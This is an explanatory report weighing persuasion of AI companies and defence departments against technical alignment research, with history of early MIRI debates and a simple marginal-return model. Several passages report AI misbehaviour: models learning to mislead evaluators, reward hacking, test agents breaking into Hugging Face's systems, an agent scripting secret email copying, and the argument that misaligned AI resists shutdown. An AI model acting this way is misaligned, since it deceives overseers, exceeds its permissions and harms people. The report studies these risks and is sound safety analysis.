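# Making AI Companies and Defence Departments Safety-Conscious, Compared with Technical Alignment Research

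## What is being compared?

A capable engineer who wants to reduce the danger from advanced artificial intelligence could spend ten years on either of two kinds of work. One is technical alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend and how to check that they do. The other is safety promotion, which means persuading colleagues and managers at Google, or officials at a defence ministry, to care about the dangers and to demand evidence of safety before anyone deploys a powerful system. Since about 2012 some people have argued that safety promotion does more good for each year of work, but the question remains unsettled.

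The comparison is between the marginal returns of work in the two fields, meaning the good done by one more person-year or dollar, given what others already do. A vital field can offer a poor marginal return if it already has plenty of able people. The good done is measured by its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action. If Google would have delayed a product anyway, an employee who argued for the delay made no difference by arguing, even if her case was sound.

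Safety promotion is also easy to confuse with movement building, which increases the number, skill and influence of people who work on a cause. *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, a guide posted on the forum LessWrong in 2012, classed safety promotion as direct work on the problem and movement building as "meta-work", which builds up money, skills and supporters for later use. For example, someone who recruits ten students into AI safety has built the movement but has not yet changed a decision at Google.

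### Why advanced AI might be dangerous

The companies here are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. Several of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Their engineers adjust a model over many examples until its outputs score well, rather than writing rules for its behaviour, and the score measures only part of what they want.

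The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. Sometimes the score is a poor stand-in for the aim. In one experiment, training on people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making more of the answers correct. In other cases the score is fine but the model learns the wrong lesson from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

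A lost coin harms nobody, but the same kind of fault is a worry in a system that can plan, write software and operate other machines. A system with this fault is misaligned, meaning that it pursues objectives its developers did not intend. There is an old theoretical argument that such a system would tend to resist correction because, whatever its objective, having more resources would help to achieve it and being switched off would not. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control: an AI system has capabilities that could undermine human oversight, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity.

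Experts disagree about how likely all this is. Some of those whom Bengio and colleagues cite find human extinction plausible. Others hold that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch bad behaviour in time. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He knows the techniques well, having co-invented a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, but his estimate is a personal judgement.

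The experimental evidence for loss of control is thinner than the alarm about it might suggest. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception, reward hacking (scoring well by an unintended shortcut) and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. Most of the findings pointed towards danger, but they came from artificial settings, and no study showed convincingly that its result would hold in ordinary use. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

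A case outside the laboratory followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *'Significant loss of control'*, in Hindustan Times, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models did this as a by-product of trying to solve the test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all been present. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty about whether one will happen as a sign that people will stay in charge.

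The exact probability is not much help to the engineer choosing a career, because it raises or lowers the value of both her options together. The options differ in where the remedy has to come from.

### Why a safety method needs a willing user

The panel drew two lessons from the Hugging Face break-in, and they point to different remedies. One was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Fixing this required no new science, but someone had to insist on those practices. The other, which the panel considered more serious, was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Even developers who care a great deal about this problem may not know how to fix it.

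A safety method therefore does good only after adoption, meaning that a developer uses it on the systems where it matters. But adopting a poor method may not help. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that this was caused by training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions hidden in text. If so, a safety measure that the company had willingly adopted produced a new fault.

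Whether a developer adopts a method depends partly on its alignment tax, the extra expense, delay or lost performance from using it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses: getting those who would bear the tax to accept it, for instance by persuading them, or doing research that lowers it. These are nearly the same as the two strategies compared here. On the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara describe the extremes. With no tax, developers have no reason to deploy an unaligned system, so there is little need to persuade them. If alignment removes all of a system's performance, the choice is between an unaligned system and none, so persuading a developer to be careful means persuading it to give up the product. They expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes, where a lower tax can make up for some unwillingness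 to accept it, and vice versa.

### Four routes of persuasion

The most direct route is to join the organisation. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a careers guide, suggests that an employee can become part of a company's "conscience" by talking about risk with colleagues, organising internal complaints and, in bad cases, blowing the whistle or resigning. It warns that these actions will probably make no difference in many cases and can backfire, and it advises against taking a job mainly to influence the company's culture. It also suggests that criticism is far more effective from a high performer, who should spend almost all her working time doing her job well. An engineer who joins Google to persuade it may therefore spend nine of the ten years on ordinary engineering, some of which may make the company's models more powerful.

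Advising from outside avoids that problem. Non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research work on tests for dangerous capabilities, and think tanks and government institutes study how companies should manage the risk. Outside advisers can publish unwelcome findings without asking a manager, but they see less of what companies are doing. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, and that they usually limit what they say about their training data. People move between the two positions. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead and now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

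A persuader can also try to change what a whole profession regards as competent work, so that engineers expect certain precautions wherever they work. The nearest thing to an example is the spread of the safety framework, a developer's published policy stating which capabilities or test results trigger which precautions. Anthropic published one in 2023. 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced the similar policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced within the following year, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Anthropic's rivals may have imitated it, but the timing is also consistent with all three companies responding to the same public worry, so it is hard to tell how much difference Anthropic's example made.

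The remaining route is to organise the staff, because an employee acting alone would be ignored. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reports that more than 100 Google AI employees then asked their chief scientist, in a letter, to adopt the same limits. NewsGhana's *Tech Workers Rebel as Pentagon Blacklists Anthropic Over AI Guardrails* (2026) counts 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI on a separate open letter. The letters are evidence that staff will organise, but only indirect evidence that they would do so over misalignment, because both concerned what governments may do with AI that works as intended.

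Lobbying for laws is a different activity, and the 2012 guide listed it separately. A law binds a developer even if its managers remain unconvinced, whereas all four routes of safety promotion work by changing the mind of someone inside the organisation or the pressures that person feels at work. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because an official who has been persuaded may write a safety test into a purchasing contract, which the supplier then has to pass even if nobody there has been persuaded.

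### Belief, promise and conduct

In this report, an organisation is "safety-conscious" if its decisions, and not only its statements, show that it accepts cost or delay to avoid a serious accident. People often confuse three things that need separating: what the people in an organisation believe, what the organisation promises, and what it does under pressure, such as when a rival is about to release a product or a large customer threatens to leave.

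Concern about AI risk, and even a public promise to address it, may not change what a company does. OpenAI had employees who worried about advanced AI, and it publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the problem, but the team reportedly did not get it. Several senior members left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI dissolved the team, as 80,000 Hours recounts.

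Promises deserve particular suspicion because they can benefit whoever makes them. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay by a critic of the AI companies, argues that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Even if the essay's conclusion is wrong, a statement that is profitable to make is weak evidence that a company will give anything up for safety. 80,000 Hours tells job-seekers to look at big expenditures, corporate deals and other costly investments, not just at company statements or the opinions of staff. This report sorts the later evidence into beliefs, promises and conduct, so that a survey answer or a published policy isn't treated as equivalent to an action such as delaying a launch.

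### Companies and defence departments

Few organisations can build the most advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the largest training runs will cost more than a billion by 2027 if training costs keep growing as they have since 2020. Large companies can afford the computing power this requires. States can too, which is one reason why people who discuss safety promotion mention Google and a defence department together. Because so few organisations can build these systems, someone trying to persuade them can hope to know many of the decision-makers personally.

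The two also share traits that make them hard to persuade. Both keep secrets, companies to protect their products and defence departments to protect their operations. Sometimes they keep secrets jointly. Tucker (2026), for example, reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that even safety measures had become confidential. Both also have rivals. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. Governments reason similarly about foreign powers, particularly when they doubt that the other side is taking precautions.

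An AI company needs revenue, and accidents that frighten customers reduce it, so people urging the company to be careful can appeal to its self-interest. A defence department exists to deter and win wars. Its officials weigh the danger of a faulty system against the danger of facing an enemy who has a better one, and they may see caution as the greater risk.

AI companies and defence departments also differ in who can influence decisions. Engineers at an AI company have scarce skills, can leave for a competitor and can embarrass their employer in public, which gives them leverage over executives. Officers and civil servants work under orders, and openly campaigning against a minister's policy can end their careers. But a directive from the top of a defence department binds a very large organisation at once, so there are fewer people to persuade, though they are harder to reach and the next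 government may replace them.

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks and some of their test results, so outsiders can compare what they promise with what they do. Much of what a defence department does with AI is classified, so outsiders may be unable to tell for years whether it is being careful.

Companies and defence departments also influence different conditions for loss of control, which the early arguments about who would build AGI could easily miss. The Pentagon now gets its frontier models largely from companies. Of the three conditions, a developer's training choices shape capability and propensity. The military customer decides much of the third, environment: which networks a model can reach, which actions it may take unsupervised, and how critical the systems that depend on it are. Each side can treat safety as the other's job. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have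 a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that the Pentagon's chief technology officer places the duty to safeguard models on the companies.

The customer can also push a developer towards fewer limits. When Anthropic held to its two restrictions, the Pentagon moved to designate it a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced a deal for classified systems on the same day, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Persuading a company's managers is not enough if a customer of that size wants fewer limits.

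### Where the strategies overlap

Many people do both kinds of work in one job. An alignment researcher at a frontier developer has stronger models and more computing power for her research than she would have elsewhere. She also sits in meetings where her colleagues decide what to release. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about working at a frontier company, lists a responsible company's potential to shift the industry's culture among the possible benefits, but notes that some very important safety work happens elsewhere.

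Alignment research can persuade people to take safety seriously even when that isn't its purpose. A test in which a model deceives its overseers may do more to convince a sceptical manager than years of argument. Persuasion can also lead to more research, since a manager who takes the danger seriously may fund a larger alignment team.

It helps to classify a safety researcher's work at an AI company by its effects rather than her job title. Even if her contract says "research scientist", a better alignment method she invents at Google counts as technical alignment research, while a release that managers delay because she objected counts as safety promotion. Some careers will produce little of either. A critic of safety research at AI companies points out that managers can tell an employee to do research she never signed up for, leaving her to comply or lose her job.

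## Where did the argument come from?

The argument took shape in 2012 and 2013 around the Singularity Institute, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff expected that somebody would eventually build a machine far more intelligent than people. They thought this would end in disaster unless the machine's goals closely matched what people want, and they called a machine with such goals a "Friendly AI". The institute wanted to develop the theory of how to make one, then either build it or give the theory to others building AGI.

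Giving away alignment theory helps only if the recipients want it. Much of the early debate about persuasion came from disagreement over whether they would.

### The 2012 list

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, wrote *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* because people kept asking him that question. His guide covered meta-work, direct work, and strategy work, which means finding out which kinds of direct work would help. Muehlhauser thought the field was still at an early stage of strategy work, so he listed kinds of direct work that people had proposed, without ranking them. The list included safety promotion, research on safe designs, research on confining an AI, and banning AGI altogether. He had forgotten safety promotion in his first draft and added it after publication, with a one-sentence description.

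Muehlhauser warned that people who gave only to meta-work, such as movement building, might never give to anything else. He suggested that they also give a small sum, perhaps $15 a month, to strategy or direct work. He admitted that the categories overlap, since the same awareness-raising might bring in donations or support a political campaign.

The claim that safety promotion was the best option came from a reader's comment, not from Muehlhauser. The reader called it a "clear winning strategy" because almost nothing bad could come of it and it needed only ordinary skills such as networking and persuasion. This reasoning leaves out how much good the work does, and an easy, harmless activity can still achieve nothing. Another reader doubted that it was harmless, since AI researchers might believe the part of the warning about AI's power and ignore the part about its danger.

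Another objection was that persuading designers might not change what they make. One commenter argued that in the car, aircraft and computer industries, consumers and governments decide how much safety they want, and manufacturers mostly comply. Designers often provide only the safety that users will pay for, so an engineer who becomes convinced that a car needs a stronger frame still has to sell the car at a price people accept.

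The reply to the commercial objection was that AI projects could become dangerous before they had a product to sell, so researchers needed to think about safety before they even developed their theories. This is a good answer for laboratory accidents. It is weaker for systems already on sale, because customers can influence the company, though many of the people a severe accident would harm are not customers. The objection also weakens the case for persuading engineers more than the case for persuasion in general. If manufacturers follow their buyers, then it is worth persuading large buyers such as defence departments.

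### Would a reckless developer listen?

A few months before Muehlhauser's guide appeared, Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the institute. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. Karnofsky thought that relying on an untested theory was extremely dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if someone switched on a machine that was argued to be Friendly, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

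Karnofsky also accused the institute of ignoring the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it for the driver to accept or reject, whereas an agent would work out the best action and carry it out. He expected advanced AI to be usable as a tool, which would let people examine its reasoning and experiment safely. He was more than 90% confident that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

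Most of this argument is an attack on one research programme, and someone could accept all of it and still favour more experimental technical research. But one step is about persuasion. Some people had told Karnofsky that even if tools were possible, a programmer might launch an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He answered that this programmer would already be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and would have no reason to use a theory of Friendliness that slowed the project down. He suggested security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, "rather than developing theories or raising awareness".

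If Karnofsky was right, neither strategy works on truly reckless developers, who won't adopt the researcher's method or heed the persuader's warning. Persuasion can only work on developers who are careless because they lack information, or who would take a precaution if somebody inside the company insisted on it. He did not estimate how many developers were like that. He complained that the institute spent most of its time on activities, such as blog posts and "rationality training", that did little to engage the people likely to build AGI.

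### Safety for other people's projects

Fox and Sotala criticised the institute from a more sympathetic position in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013). They described its plan as developing a perfect theory and then building a safe AGI before anyone else built an AGI of any kind. They didn't believe it could win that race. The AGI projects of the time, such as OpenCog, were big, messy systems that combined many imperfect techniques. A team willing to work this way, without waiting for a proof of safety, would probably finish first. Fox and Sotala therefore wanted the institute to spend some of its effort on imperfect safety measures for systems like these.

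They illustrated the choice with two invented sets of numbers. The perfect theory might have a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. Stopgap measures might have a 40% chance of success, but success would bring only a "40% promise of safety". Fox and Sotala left the multiplication to the reader:

- Perfect theory: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10
- Stopgap measures: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

On these figures, the stopgap measures are 1.6 times as good. The result depends heavily on how much safety they provide. If their success brought a 25% chance of safety instead of 40%, the two plans would be equal at 0.10, and below 25% the perfect theory would be better.

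Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, disputed this number in the first comment. He had seen many ideas that their inventors thought had perhaps a 40% chance of working and that he was sure had none. His explanation was that each time a machine rewrites its own code, there may be a small, independent risk of corrupting its goals. Over a billion rewrites, a risk of one in a million each time makes corruption practically certain. For the original goals to have even a 40% chance of surviving, the risk per rewrite would have to be slightly less than one in a billion. Yudkowsky said he was not demanding perfection, but he thought anyone satisfied with a rough 40% would never examine the problem closely enough to discover that the true figure was near zero.

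The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to a machine that rewrites itself an enormous number of times with nobody correcting the errors. The argument is much weaker if people build and test each new version. Fox and Sotala had anticipated part of the disagreement. They granted that the perfect theory would be the right project, even if it were unlikely to succeed, if the first AGI were certain to undergo explosive self-improvement soon after its creation. But they did not think anyone could be certain of that, and remarked that an intuitive estimate of 99% really means about 70%.

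This dispute was between two kinds of technical work, so the estimates of 0.16 and 0.10 don't show that persuasion beats research. They bear on persuasion only because stopgap measures are meant for other people's machines, so the measures' 40% chance of success has to include the chance that those people use them. Fox and Sotala acknowledged that the builders might be better placed than the institute to design the measures. Even then, they said, the institute should "evangelize" safety to other researchers and offer them useful theoretical insights.

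### How early does safety have to go in?

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to argue about strategy. The meeting also included Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there and later the chief executive of Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript, which it had edited and paraphrased, so the transcript is a better guide to the participants' positions than to their exact words.

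Yudkowsky began by saying that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI should do the job itself. He had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with a set of results that would make its machine safe. To succeed, he thought, a project would need a very high level of concern from the start, far above what he saw in existing AI projects. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software. Engineers who have to guarantee how a program behaves choose a different design from engineers who only want it to work, and the guarantees are hard to add afterwards.

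Yudkowsky agreed with the advocates of persuasion that research needs willing users, but he thought persuasion could not produce them. He wanted to gather a community that would do the research, as distinct from one that would try to influence others.

Steinhardt was not convinced that safety had to be built in from the beginning. He proposed a sliding scale, in which the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in a system's development their results can be added. Building safety in from the ground up requires the least technical work, but persuading developers to do it takes much more outreach. Someone trying to make a Google system safe could therefore persuade its engineers before they choose a design, or invent a method that works on the finished system whatever its design.

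As with the alignment tax, technical research and persuasion can partly replace each other. Steinhardt did not say how much research a year of outreach would save, so his scale can't be used to choose between them. It does imply that outreach has a deadline, because once the engineers have settled on a design, only methods that can be added late are useful.

His real disagreement with Yudkowsky was over whether such methods can exist at all. To test this, Amodei supposed that somebody, probably Google within 10 or 20 years, built a system that could see about as well as a person, using statistical methods that nobody fully understood. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put it inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would, provided it only formed beliefs about the world and did not decide what to do. He was worried about the parts of a machine that choose actions and alter the machine itself.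 He thought people might salvage components from an AI built without safety in mind, but probably could not make its whole design safe afterwards.

His reason was that good behaviour in tests might not last. An AI whose real goal is to produce smiles would pass every test while its only way of getting them was to make people happy. Once it was powerful enough to cover the world in pictures of smiling faces, it would do that instead, without malfunctioning by its own standards. Steinhardt and Amodei found the example implausible. They thought a machine that knew enough about people to make them happy would have to be very strangely designed to end up with such a crude goal. Amodei suggested that safety and competence might go together, with many dangerous machines failing for other reasons before they could do much harm. Yudkowsky agreed that a machine has to work in order to be safe, but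 said that an unsafe machine could still work.

That exchange matters here because, if competence brought safety with it, developers would pursue safety for their own reasons and wouldn't need persuading. Steinhardt did think developers had a strong incentive to solve one central problem, getting a machine to work out what people want, well before AI surpassed humans. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt said he didn't know of anyone, though he soon pointed to research in which a program infers a driver's preferences by watching them drive. Yudkowsky considered that far too simple to count.

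### Research as a way of recruiting

At the beginning of 2013 Muehlhauser had moved MIRI's emphasis from strategy research to technical research. His argument to the meeting was about marginal returns, and he was not comparing technical research with persuasion. One of several reasons he gave was that nobody else would start on the technical problems. Another was that some strategic questions, such as how much harder a Friendly AI is to build than an unfriendly one, could be answered only by people trying to design a Friendly AI. Meanwhile, other groups had taken over much of MIRI's earlier work on strategy, community building and training in reasoning.

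His other reasons for doing technical research concerned its value as outreach. Technical problems attracted exceptionally able thinkers more easily than strategy did, and he could then get them interested in strategy too. For example, some participants from MIRI's technical workshops were joining a reading group he was starting on a draft of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about advanced AI. He had also found that academics responded much better to technical research.

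Karnofsky thought MIRI was recruiting too narrowly. He thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team Yudkowsky had trained, and that it needed to become an academic field, like string theory. In his view, MIRI could do a great deal of good by "raising the profile of this issue in the right academic community", by which he meant researchers like Steinhardt who actually worked on AI. He wanted to convince them that the danger was real, that they should be careful, and that they should work on the problem themselves. The same campaign would then make the people building AI more cautious and lead to more safety research.

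Yudkowsky doubted that academics would do the research well. He said people kept inventing schemes for Friendly AI without asking how those schemes might fail, a question computer security experts routinely ask. Karnofsky replied that people behave this way when they don't take a subject seriously, and that good academics would criticise their own ideas once they cared. He thought academics' main shortcoming was that they rarely choose problems by importance, while Yudkowsky thought they lacked several other things as well.

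He also worried about timing, because he could not picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier. He estimated that specifying the right goals was only about a tenth of the work, and that the rest was building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard. Publishing how to do the rest could help careless projects too.

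The dispute puzzled Muehlhauser, who already thought of much of his daily work as engaging academics. The remaining disagreement was largely about which academics to approach and how. Steinhardt and Amodei believed that a clear description in plain English would be enough, because researchers know how to turn a problem they understand into mathematics. In the summary of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published with the transcript, Yudkowsky answers that MIRI must expect to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before it can hand the rest to anyone else. If he was right, outreach to researchers takes a lot of work, most of it technical.

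In a follow-up conversation published by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt blamed distance in culture and communication more than the difficulty of MIRI's arguments. He would have started with the harm that badly engineered systems already cause and society's growing reliance on autonomous ones, rather than with superintelligence, and asked how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but said some people were not excited about the framing.

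### Could officials be persuaded?

Late in the October conversation, the group turned from researchers to governments. Yudkowsky brought up Leo Szilard, the physicist who set out to make people take the nuclear chain reaction seriously. Szilard won over a reluctant Enrico Fermi and then got Albert Einstein to send a letter to President Roosevelt, who paid attention. Yudkowsky did not expect this approach to work any more. Karnofsky strongly disagreed. He argued that once someone says a technology could have military implications and calls for care, it is "not that hard to get powerful people to back you up".

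Amodei gave the example of NASA, which takes the danger from asteroids seriously though the yearly risk is tiny. He also believed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had for a time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. This was the closest anyone came to evidence about a defence department, but it was only a recollection. Declining to fund research is also easier than slowing down a weapon that a rival may also be building.

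Yudkowsky replied by listing five dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and unfriendly AI. He thought governments could understand only the first three. He could imagine prominent AI scientists persuading politicians to spend $100 million on AI to fight terrorism, but he was less sure that anybody could explain the safety problem to them. An official may well remember that AI is powerful but forget the safety problem.

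At the meeting, Amodei mentioned Google as a likely builder, and DARPA came up as an agency that had once shown caution. Karnofsky planned to start with academics. The comparison now familiar from discussions of safety promotion combines these elements, but none of the five participants proposed Google and a defence department as a pair of organisations to persuade.

### What would have changed their minds?

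The participants knew they had little evidence about persuasion. When Karnofsky claimed that academics would do good work once they took the problem seriously, he added that neither this claim nor Yudkowsky's view was testable. He was too pessimistic, because a campaign among AI researchers could test both, though it would take years.

Yudkowsky named several things that would have changed his mind. If the National Security Agency had secretly been running a large and successful Friendly AI project, he would have been wrong that nobody was working on the problem. He would have been much more optimistic about civilisation if he had expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat worse than the last, that people could chart and learn from. He also said the problem would be easier than he feared if people could read an AI's internal workings fairly easily. If outsiders began to produce theories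 of Friendly AI and find the flaws in them, he would accept that they had acquired the skill.

In 2012 Karnofsky had set out what might change his mind about whether the institute deserved money. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised reply from the institute, and he said that impressive achievements or endorsements might also change his view. He would have needed different evidence to give up his hopes for persuasion, such as AI researchers who accepted the danger and carried on exactly as before, or officials who heard the warning and responded only by funding faster development.

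Steinhardt's scale suggests a way to test Yudkowsky's claim that safety can't be added to a finished design. If safety methods worked only on systems designed around them, he would have been right, and more research could not make up for a lack of outreach. A method that made an existing system safe, and that an unconcerned developer adopted because it was cheap, would be strong evidence against his claim.

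MIRI eventually changed its strategy. MIRI (2024) reported that it now put policy, communications and research on technical governance ahead of technical alignment research, and that it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. This aim is more drastic than the one Karnofsky had urged in 2013, since it relies on governments to stop developers rather than on making developers careful. MIRI still expected persuasion to be difficult and called it only the most viable path, which it could have become just because the alternatives looked worse. The change therefore doesn't show that Yudkowsky had been wrong about how hard officials are to persuade.

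## How could the two returns be estimated?

Steinhardt's sliding scale implied that outreach and technical research can partly replace each other, but he did not estimate how much of one would replace a given amount of the other. A simple model shows which numbers matter. It is an illustration, not a published estimate, and its figures are invented except where a source is named.

### A model with two factors

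Let T be the chance that an adequate safety method exists in time. Let A be the chance that the developer that matters adopts the method if it exists. The chance of a good outcome through this path is T × A. Research mainly raises T, and safety promotion mainly raises A.

Suppose T is 0.4 and A is 0.2, so that the chance of a good outcome is 0.08. One more researcher might raise T by 0.001, or one more persuader might raise A by the same amount. The gain is the size of the step multiplied by the other factor:

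- Research: 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002
- Persuasion: 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004

Persuasion does twice as much good here, so research would have to raise its factor twice as much to match it. Out of 100 possible futures, a method exists in 40, but the developer adopts it in only 8 of those, which leaves 32 where persuasion could still help. No method exists in the other 60, and the developer would have used one in only 12 of them.

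In general, persuasion is better when it raises A by a larger percentage than research raises T. The better option can therefore change as the work succeeds. If persuaders raised A to 0.4, equal steps in A and T would be worth the same, and above 0.4 research would be better.

The model leaves out futures in which AI turns out safe without any special method. These futures affect the comparison only if one kind of work makes them more likely. The model also leaves out developers who respond to a warning by stopping altogether.

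Developers can also adopt a method partially. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay about safety work within AI companies, describes several levels of support that a company might give to reducing misalignment risk. According to the essay, the danger would be minimal if every developer complied with the strictest level, but this is unlikely under competitive pressure. A can therefore stand for an average across levels of adoption. A 10% chance of full adoption, plus a 40% chance of half-hearted adoption that gives a quarter of the protection, also comes to 0.2.

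### Several developers

Suppose three companies are competing, and the first to build a dangerously capable system decides the outcome. Each company's contribution to A is the chance that it is first times the chance that it adopts the method.

| Developer | Chance of being first | Chance of adopting | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

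A is still 0.2, but an employee of X can usually influence only X. If she raises its chance of adopting by 0.001, the gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0002, the same as the researcher's. At Z the gain would be 0.00008, less than half as much. The researcher still gains 0.0002 if she publishes, because all three companies can use her method. Persuasion has its twofold advantage only if it raises adoption across the whole industry by as much as research raises T, though one company may be easier to persuade than three.

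The outcome could also depend on the least careful developer, if a single misaligned system anywhere is enough for disaster. Take two companies that decide independently, a careful one with a 0.8 chance of adopting the method and a careless one with a 0.25 chance. Both have to adopt it, so A is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. A step of 0.001 is now worth:

- 0.0001 at the careful company (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.001)
- 0.00032 at the careless company (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.001)
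- 0.0002 in research, as before

An engineer who cares about safety will probably find it easier to get hired and listened to at the careful company, but her persuasion there does half as much good as research. Persuading the careless company to take the same step does more than three times as much good, but that company may be full of the people Karnofsky thought would ignore any warning.

Adding developers makes this worse. If ten companies each have a 0.8 chance of adopting the method, the chance that all ten do is only about 0.11. That figure assumes the companies decide independently, and it would be higher if they copied each other's precautions. The difficulty of getting every company to adopt the method separately is one reason to favour a law, which can bind every company in a country at once.

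### Side effects of each strategy

Some research makes an existing method less burdensome to use, which lowers the alignment tax and so raises A. A project that raises T by 0.001 and A by 0.0005 is worth 0.0002 + 0.0002 = 0.0004, as much as the persuader's year. Research that only lowers the tax raises A but not T, as persuasion does.

Persuasion can likewise raise T if it wins money for research, but persuaders may have little time for it. If an engineer at Google spends nine-tenths of her time on ordinary engineering, as the careers advice from 80,000 Hours implies she should, she has a tenth left for persuasion. To match a full-time researcher, she must raise A by 0.0005 a year, so each hour of her persuasion must raise A five times as much as an hour of research raises T. She may manage this if colleagues listen to her because she is good at her ordinary job.

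Persuasion can also backfire, as one reader of Muehlhauser's guide warned. Let p be the chance that a year of persuasion lowers A by 0.001 instead of raising it. The expected value of persuasion is then 0.0004 × (1 − 2p), which equals the value of research when p is 25% and falls to zero when p is 50%. If failures do three times as much damage as successes do good, persuasion becomes worse than research when p passes 12.5%, and harmful on average when p passes 25%. If research can also backfire, persuasion remains the better choice up to somewhat higher values of p, but the values at which it becomes harmful don't change.

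Someone who thinks persuasion usually helps may still have reason to prefer research, because a one-in-five chance that persuasion does harm is enough if the harm is large.

### Short and long timelines

The timing of advanced AI affects the two strategies differently, because research can take many years to mature, while the effects of persuasion can fade as convinced managers leave. As an extreme case, suppose persuasion helps only if AI arrives within five years and research helps only if AI arrives later. If the chance of an early arrival is s, persuasion is worth 0.0004 × s and research is worth 0.0002 × (1 − s). The two are equal when s is one-third.

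In a review of the field commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens estimated a 25–75% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI able to change society radically, would arrive within five years. That range extends both below and above one-third. He also judged that the large majority of existing safety work would be most useful if such AI were at least two decades away, and he recommended shifting effort to work that produces results sooner.

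But a short timeline also leaves less time to invent a safety method. Suppose T is only 0.1 if AI arrives soon. Raising A by 0.001 is then worth 0.0001, while a quick research project that raises T by 0.001 is still worth 0.0002. Short timelines favour fast work, which may be persuasion or research. They favour persuasion in particular if a good method is nearly ready, or if the persuader asks for something other than adoption, such as a delay.

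Funders can plan for several possible AI timelines. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, has set up a team to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. An individual engineer can't split her career that way, though she can do quick work now and reconsider if AI takes longer than she expected.

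### Would someone else have done it?

The gains estimated so far hold only if nobody else would have done the engineer's work. If a laboratory would otherwise have hired someone who produced 80% as much, her counterfactual effect there is only the remaining 20%, or 0.00004 instead of 0.0002. But if the other candidate moves to an equally useful safety project, the field still gains nearly a whole researcher.

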